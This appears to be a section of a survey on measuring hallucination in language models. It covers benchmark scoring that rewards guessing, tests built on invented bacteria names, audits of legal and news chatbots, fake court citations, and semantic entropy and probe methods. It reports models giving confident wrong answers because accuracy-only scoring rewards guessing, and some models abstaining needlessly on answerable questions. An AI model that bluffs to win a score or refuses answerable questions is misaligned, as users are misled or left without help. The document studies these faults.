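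2. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has about 1 chance in 365 of earning a point, and someone who declines has none.
3. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models.
4. They therefore tend to choose models that guess, and to pass over methods that reduce hallucination at some cost in accuracy.

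Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Its instructions might still favor guessing, because a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

OpenAI's results for two of its older small models on SimpleQA show the effect:

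| Reply | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would be enough to reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues ran their own comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, with and without an instruction to guess when unsure. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. With it, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini stayed about the same at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable only because it declined 63.2% of the questions. The instruction cut that to 1.5% but raised its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions. For every hundred questions, this added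 fewer than six correct answers and about 56 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A calibrated model that has had only its initial training on text should give false answers at a rate of at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, because later training can teach a model to abstain.

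### Penalties and thresholds

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model's best answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score of giving it is

q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if q is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

The threshold t is how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues use four penalties, and the last two columns apply them to an answer that is 60% or 80% likely to be right:

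| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A well-calibrated model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 of being the capital of Australia should name it if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0 or 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3 or 9. Accuracy corresponds to a penalty of 0 and AA-Omniscience's net score to a penalty of 1, so the net score rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

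The choice of penalty for wrong answers can change how a model is judged. With 79% of its answers right and 12% wrong, Fable 5.2 would score about 43 with a penalty of 3 and about −29 with a penalty of 9. A program that always abstained would score 0, which is better than Fable 5.2's score with the larger penalty. That comparison would be unfair because nothing in the test indicated such a large penalty, and the model might have abstained more if it had.

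An equivalent scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their prompts because they consider it easier to understand.

### The open-rubric experiment

A penalty can't guide a model's behaviour unless the model is told about it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule alongside the question. AA-Omniscience partly does this, since its prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong but, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, not how much better.

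To test the idea, the researchers asked whether different ways of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucination. In this check, a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the check. Under the closed rubric, the models received only the question. Under the open rubric, they also received the scoring rule, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. In each cell below, the first number is the mean score per question without the check and the second is the score with it:

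| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

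The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. But the share of questions answered wrongly (the first column minus the second) also fell, from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds.

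With the open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating the rule in the prompt also helped without the check. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did under the closed rubric. At the larger penalties, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time, which is good evidence of overconfidence.

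The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it looks because the improvement came from a different procedure. A model that must always answer can't use a check that makes it abstain, so the researchers instead prompted it to choose the better of the two answers. A developer could have done the same under the closed rubric. The second column also shows that the check improved every model's score when the penalty was hidden. In this experiment, penalizing errors was enough to favor the check, and stating the penalty mainly helped the models adjust.

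The researchers ran the four models at their default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so the experiment wasn't a controlled comparison. It also covered only short questions, and the check requires running the model at least three times per question.

### Objections to changing the scores

This experiment didn't train any model on open-rubric scores, so it doesn't test the claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist. It shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject a useful method, but not how often they act on that reason. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. This is a partial counterexample to the claim, because it shows that a developer that cares about errors can accept a lower score. Still, companies advertise their models' accuracy on such tests, and this probably has some effect on what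 they build.

A second objection is that hardly anyone tells a chatbot that a wrong answer will lose three points. Kalai and colleagues agree that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, but reply that an open rubric tests whether a model can control its guessing, as a student does in an exam with known rules. This ability is useful, but a model could have it and still guess too much when nobody mentions a penalty, so a benchmark of everyday behaviour would need to leave the rule out.

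Choosing the penalty is also hard. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Testing a range of penalties avoids having to choose one, but leaderboards usually rank models by a single number, and two models may swap places as the penalty changes.

Penalizing wrong answers can also reward abstention. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 on AA-Omniscience and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They reply that no real model came close to this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The best models now score far above 0, so constant abstention no longer looks competitive.

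OpenAI argues that adding a few good hallucination tests while leaving existing benchmarks alone, as some would prefer, has little effect because hundreds of other tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has since combined a hallucination measure with other benchmarks by including the non-hallucination rate in its main index, though the rate's small weight and awkward denominator limit what this can achieve.

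Another alternative is to ask a model how confident it is in each answer and measure its calibration. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, reports calibration alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave every answer 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all right. The model that was always wrong might be harmless to a reader who noticed the confidence figures, but many readers would ignore them.

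None of these scoring rules deals well with hedged answers. A grader has to force "I would guess 1973" into one of the categories, although it is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. Kalai and colleagues chose the categories for simplicity and say that better benchmarks should handle hedged language.

### Questions about things that don't exist

A test can avoid rewarding lucky guesses by asking about something invented, since the only correct response is then to recognise the problem with the question. Bang and colleagues' question about the Storyhouse bookshop is an example.

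Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, tried this on 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. They made up 200 names for bacteria, 50 of each of four types:

| Type of name | Example |
|---|---|
| two English words | *Amber Field* |
| invented Latin | *Solispira lumina* |
| real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
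| invented genus, real species name | *Temporibacter coli* |

Each model had to rate how much is known about the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or reply "NA" if the name wasn't a real or recognised species. Any rating counted as a hallucination. Of 11,399 replies, 66% were "NA", 33.6% were hallucinations and the rest were technical failures.

Individual models hallucinated on between 0.5% (gpt-5-nano) and 92% (Llama 3.2 3B) of the fabricated names. The full GPT-5 did slightly worse than gpt-5-nano, its smallest version, at 2.5%. But gpt-5-nano also replied "NA" about twice as often as most other models when asked about real bacteria, so its low hallucination rate may come partly from a general tendency to reply "NA". A test with only fabricated names can't detect this tendency, because a model that always replied "NA" would get a perfect score. The test also needs a matching set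 of real names, so that needless abstentions count against a model.

Prompt wording also mattered, at least for weaker models. Münch and colleagues compared three prompts of increasing detail. Llama 3 8B accepted 98% of the invented names with the shortest prompt, 97.5% with the second and 74% with the longest. Both longer prompts included an instruction to reply "NA" to unrecognised names, so that instruction was not enough by itself. The longest also gave concrete criteria for each rating, such as the number of scientific articles about a species, which may have helped.

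These hallucinations are milder than most because the models only had to give a rating. A model that rated *Solispira lumina* as "limited" had not invented a shape, a habitat or a disease for it. Nothing is known about this species, so "limited" is not far from the truth, whereas "extensive" is plainly a fabrication. A single rate that counts both as errors treats them as equally bad.

The 92% can't be compared with the 57% for Fable 5.2 either, because the 92% is a share of names that were all fake, while the 57% is a share of the difficult but answerable questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A model might reliably reject an invented bacterium because the name is completely unfamiliar, and still give a confident wrong answer about a real one that it can only partly recall.

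## Audits of answers in law, news and citations

An audit tests a product that people already use, such as a legal research service or the free version of ChatGPT. The auditors ask the kinds of questions its users ask, and lawyers, journalists or other experts judge the answers, whereas most benchmarks use a fixed set of questions and automatic grading. Audits often have no answer key, so the experts need rules for what counts as a fault, and those rules can affect the result as much as the product does.

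### Legal research tools

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, released chatbots that search the companies' own databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't pick the ones that produced the worst answers. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 concerned particular courts or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 rested on a false premise.

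The graders first judged whether an answer was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect. If it was correct, they then judged whether it was grounded, meaning that its key claims cited legal sources that supported them. The paper illustrates the rules with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
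| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | yes | yes | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | yes | no, the source doesn't support it | hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | yes | no, there is no source | incomplete |
| No | no | not judged | hallucination |
| "I cannot answer that question" | refusal | not judged | incomplete |

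A true statement with a real but irrelevant citation is therefore a hallucination. LexisNexis's promise holds only in the sense that its links lead to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked its product, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a real case decided by another judge. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them.

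The last column below is calculated from the paper's rounded figures and leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. It searches a limited set of articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers rather than case law. Westlaw's product, also from Thomson Reuters, wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. This length probably raised its hallucination rate, since one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

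To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 responses using only the written rules and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. This is good agreement for such technical material. The small number of questions is a bigger limitation, because with 202 questions a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

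These results are out of date, because the researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis had released a new version of its product by the time they published. But the paper came out in a journal in 2025, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the journal version for its present-tense statement that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Today's products could be much better, and the 2024 figures can't show whether they are.

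### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit led by the BBC. For its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of four chatbots. The 30 main questions came from real audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which could not be graded against an answer key. The journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues with accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added slant and context.

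| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that AI assistants "routinely misrepresent news content". The 45% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It includes answers that gave no sources, which Magesh and colleagues would have classed as incomplete, as well as answers whose sources didn't support them, which they would have called hallucinations. Significant problems with accuracy, the closest match to factual error, affected 20% of answers. Without Gemini, the 45% would fall to about 34%.

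The prompts may have raised the number of sourcing errors. Each began by asking the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would type this, and it gives the chatbot more chances to credit that broadcaster with something it never reported. The journalists were well placed to spot such errors, but they also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content.

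Even so, the audit found that results differed widely between questions, and the prompts are unlikely to explain this. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing. Answers also seem to have improved since an earlier BBC audit. In the BBC's part of the work, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%.

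In audits of chatbots' answers about elections, the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on various topics. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reported that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead voters. Another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. The two audits used different questions and models, so the difference between 36% and 12% doesn't measure progress.

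Results also depend on the type of product. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how AI products handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

### Full Fact's daily questions

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial of AI models' answers about claims it was checking. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. In five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. The charity didn't report how many questions it had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. A rate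 would also have been unrepresentative, because every question concerned a claim that fact-checkers already thought worth investigating.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through an API, a connection for software developers, rather than the apps most people use. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These objections are fair, since a consumer app may search the web or handle images differently. Google also said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them, but Full Fact's articles were probably online by then. In the trial itself, some models corrected their answers by citing those articles, so publishing a fact-check changed later results.

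In its next project, Full Fact asks leading models the same 22 questions every day. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, people graded ten weeks of answers on five criteria: factuality, timeliness, transparency about sources and uncertainty, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Hallucination comes under factuality, while outdated answers come under timeliness.

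Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some models gave old figures as current, and several stated rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. A checker could classify the second error as either an unsupported claim or an omitted qualification, depending on how it reads the sentence.

Asking every day also reveals errors that come and go, which a single round of questions would miss, but it doesn't establish their cause. A model might answer wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday because sampling produced a different reply, because a new web page appeared or because the company updated the product. Only the first cause would make the error a confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues define the term.

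### Fake citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had hallucinated, usually fake citations. The list has grown quickly. The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the last from Vaquill AI, a company that writes about legal technology:

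| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

These counts can't be turned into a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Suppose 10 of 1,000 such filings contained a fake citation one year and 20 of 4,000 the next. The number of cases would double while the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. Charlotin warns, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

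Detection also changes. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, since better detection would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weak because judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and have little reason to reopen old ones. New rules and tools could push the count in either direction. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to court rules that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and Charlotin offers an automated reference checker. Fewer fake citations will reach a court if lawyers use such checkers before filing, but judges and opponents who use them will catch more of those that do.

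The mix of errors in the database probably also depends on what is easy to detect. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* sorted 342 of the cases by type and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. More than half of those also involved another fault, such as a false quotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, while a misdescribed case looks normal until someone reads it. Magesh and colleagues read the sources and found many answers that misdescribed real cases. Westlaw's product, for example, gave the opposite of what the US Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*.

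Auditors could estimate a rate by drawing filings at random, checking every citation and recording invented sources separately from real ones that don't support the text. They would still need to find out which filings involved AI, since lawyers made citation mistakes before chatbots existed.

### Figures from real user traffic

Unlike outsiders, AI companies have users' conversations, so they know the total number of answers needed to calculate an error rate. In a random sample of those conversations, each topic would appear about as often as users ask about it, which a list of 22 or 202 questions can't achieve. OpenAI's chart of errors in ChatGPT's production traffic comes closest to this, though it covers only requests with web browsing turned on.

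OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on flagged conversations has the same weakness as the court database. Users flag the errors they notice, so an obviously wrong date is more likely to enter the sample than a plausible but wrong citation that nobody checked. The test may therefore miss the errors that do the most harm.

### What each method misses

Some faults lie in the software around the model. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product added citations in a second step and suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw's own system had flagged as bad law, which would hide the source when a lawyer most needed to check it. A benchmark of the underlying model alone wouldn't detect such faults.

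Expert readers also notice when a source is unsuitable. In the EBU audit, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as serious reporting when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. A program that checked only whether the segment contained the claim might have accepted the answer.

Benchmarks are better than audits at detecting small differences and rare errors, because they can include thousands of questions and developers can rerun them cheaply on each new model. Audits are slow. The broadcasters collected their answers in May and June 2025 and published in October, and free chatbots could have changed a good deal in those four months. Benchmarks can also repeat a question many times with the same settings and model version and no web access. If the answer still changes, the cause is the model's own sampling rather than a new web page or software update. Full Fact's daily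 questions can't distinguish between these causes.

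## Measuring the model's uncertainty

Benchmarks and audits check an answer against something outside the model. Another approach is to measure the model's uncertainty when it generated the answer, since answers with high uncertainty are more likely to be wrong. This requires no encyclopedia or web search, and some methods give a score while the model is still generating text. These methods can estimate uncertainty from token probabilities, repeated answers to the same question, or hidden states.

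### Token probability

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it chose. Because the probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, it shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has an overall probability of only 0.36. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms instead:

length-normalised score = (1/N) × Σ ln p(token i)

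Farquhar and colleagues use this correction because it has had some success in practice, but they acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. The average can also hide uncertainty about the word that matters most. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", most of the tokens are predictable grammar, so a low probability for "Sydney" has less effect on the average. Some detectors therefore use the lowest token probability in the answer instead.

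A more basic problem is that a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.3. The entropy is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three options. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) All of this entropy comes from the wording, since every answer names the same city.

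### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy solves this problem by measuring the spread over meanings instead of wordings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and the best-known version is the 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Sample. The model answers the same question ten times at a temperature of 1, with only the random seed changing.
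2. Group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other being true. A language model judges this with the question in view, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

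P(c) is the probability of group c. If the token probabilities are available, the program adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Otherwise it uses the share of samples in each group, which gives the "discrete" version. Here is the discrete version for ten answers to the question about Australia's capital:

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy (nats) |
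|---|---|---|
| Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 | 0.90 |
| ten different cities | 10 × 0.1 × 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Canberra 10 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Sydney 10 | 1 × 0 | 0 |

Ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. The score also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so in the first row, a user who received "Canberra" would get the same warning as one who received "Sydney". Kalai and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller scale, with a check in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

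### How well it finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because they would have made the questions too easy. For each question, the model also gave one answer at a low temperature, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. The researchers then used the method to predict which of these answers were wrong.

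Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Ordinary entropy over wordings averaged 0.691, about the same as the model's assessment of its own answer and the probe on its final hidden state. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The discrete version did about as well as the full one and has the practical advantage of working on any chatbot that will answer a question ten times.

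The grouping step causes some of the mistakes. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Whether these answers mean the same thing depends on what the person asking wants to know.

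Farquhar and colleagues infer from their results that confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, were one of the main kinds of error in these models. They reason that semantic entropy beat a trained probe even though the probe can also detect other kinds of error. This evidence is only suggestive, because the probe may have been a poor one. It used only the final hidden state, and later work found better places to probe.

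### Longer answers

A paragraph makes many claims, and resampling it changes both which facts appear and what the model states about them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and they computed the semantic entropy of those answers plus the original claim.

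If the claim were "Utzon won the competition in 1957", one question might be "When did Utzon win?" New answers of 1957, 1955 and 1960, counted with the original 1957, would form groups of 2, 1 and 1, with a semantic entropy of 1.04. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions. This method detected false claims considerably better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needs 18 extra answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 21 biographies. The researchers traced most of its mistakes to badly targeted questions.

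*SelfCheckGPT* (2023), by Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, had already used repeated sampling on long answers in a simpler way. It compares each sentence of an answer with several other answers to the same request, and treats the sentence as suspicious if the others don't support it. In the best version, a language model judges whether they do. On 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, it did better than a range of other detectors, including ones that use token probabilities. Manakul, Liusie and Gales acknowledge that the best version takes a lot of computing, and that a sentence can be partly true and partly false.

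### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Li and Du object to sorting answers into strict groups because the result can depend on the order in which the program reads the answers, and one mistaken judgement about entailment can create or remove a group. They instead give each pair of answers a similarity score between 0 and 1, which combines closeness of topic with mutual entailment, and let an answer belong partly to several groups.

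They also replace the usual entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting α:

H = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.99 when α is 0.5 and 0.78 when α is 2, and it approaches the ordinary 0.90 as α approaches 1. The lower α is, the more weight rare answers get relative to common ones. Li and Du apply the formula to numbers that summarise their overlapping groups, not directly to shares like these, and report more stable estimates on question answering, particularly with few samples. These changes make the spread of answers easier to measure, but when all ten answers agree, there is still no spread to measure.

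Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, found a different limit when they tested six open models on both of Bang and colleagues' classes of hallucination. Semantic entropy was effective for extrinsic hallucinations, where the training data don't support the answer, but generally failed for intrinsic ones, where the answer departs from the supplied text. Some of the supplied passages deliberately contradict well-known facts. A model that ignores such a passage may give the same answer from memory every time, which would keep the entropy low and explain the failure.

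Their alternative uses attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. They adapted an existing method that updates a confidence score at every token:

confidence in token t = α × its probability + (1 − α) × attention × confidence in token t − 1

In the original method, "attention" is the weight on the previous token. Hajji and colleagues replaced this with the average weight on the input tokens, so confidence falls when the model stops drawing on the passage. This version was better suited to detecting intrinsic hallucinations. It also needs only one answer, whereas semantic entropy needs about ten.

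### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

A probe also works on a single answer. To train one, researchers run the model on thousands of questions and save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. They label each case, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that this formula matches the labels as closely as possible:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

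To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the results. If w·h + b is 1, the probe gives a probability of 0.73 that the answer is wrong, and if it is −1, the probability is 0.27. On a new question, the probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its hidden states anyway. But outsiders can build probes only for open models.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy, rather than whether the model's answer would be correct. They computed the labels from ten sampled answers per training question, so they didn't need reference answers. The probes predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. The probes did only slightly worse when given the hidden state at the end of the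 question, before the model began its answer.

To check that the probes weren't relying on incidental features of the questions, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B the passages that contained the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy fell as well, although it had been trained without passages. However, some of the highest scores are less impressive than they look because they came from biomedical questions, many of which have yes-or-no answers. Such answers have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

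Kossen and colleagues then used the probes to find wrong answers. On kinds of question included in the training data, they did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On other kinds, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. The researchers suggest that a model's own uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. They also share semantic entropy's blind spot, because if a model always answers "Sydney", the training label is "low entropy" even when that answer is wrong. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses such probes on answers drawn from retrieved documents.

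### Correctness that the answer doesn't show

Probes trained on correctness could in principle find repeated errors too. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the results depend heavily on which token the probe uses. Earlier work usually used the last token of the question or the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", a better choice is "Hartford", which makes the answer right or wrong. For one version of Mistral 7B, moving the probe to that token raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. The best score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 on the same trivia answers. For Llama 3, moving the probe raised the trivia AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.83.

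The researchers then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most seemed to transfer, but most of that success disappeared after the researchers subtracted what token probabilities could achieve alone. Probes still transferred between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. Hidden states therefore don't seem to contain one general signal for truth, at least not one that a simple probe can detect, so a probe trained on trivia may not work on legal questions.

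Orgad and colleagues also drew 30 answers to each trivia question and had a trained probe choose the one most likely to be right. This helped little when the model was usually right. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some other groups, including questions where the model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time but also gave the right one at least once. So the hidden states contained information about which answer was right even when the model most often gave a wrong one. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the model used this information or could have. The method also can't help if the right answer never appears among the 30.

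Repeated errors were also hard to recognise. The researchers trained probes to identify different patterns of answering from the hidden states of a single answer. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

### When the right answer is decodable

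In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) put 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model didn't favour the first token of the right answer, they checked whether they could still decode that token from the model's middle layers. The token had to score higher there than each of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys would be other places.

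They used three methods of decoding. The "logit lens" treats a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the final one and converts it into token scores. A tuned version first corrects for the differences between layers, and the third method is a trained probe. As a control, they trained another probe on randomly chosen answers:

| Method | Failures in which the right token was decodable |
|---|---|
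| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Tuned version | 33% to 43% |
| Trained probe | 27% to 31% |
| Probe trained on random answers | 10% to 15% |

A random choice among nine candidates would succeed about 11% of the time, so the control did little better than chance. The other rates were well above that, but all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so whether a model "has" the right answer depends partly on who decodes it and how. Ruscio and Thompson warn against assuming that a model believes an answer because it can be decoded.

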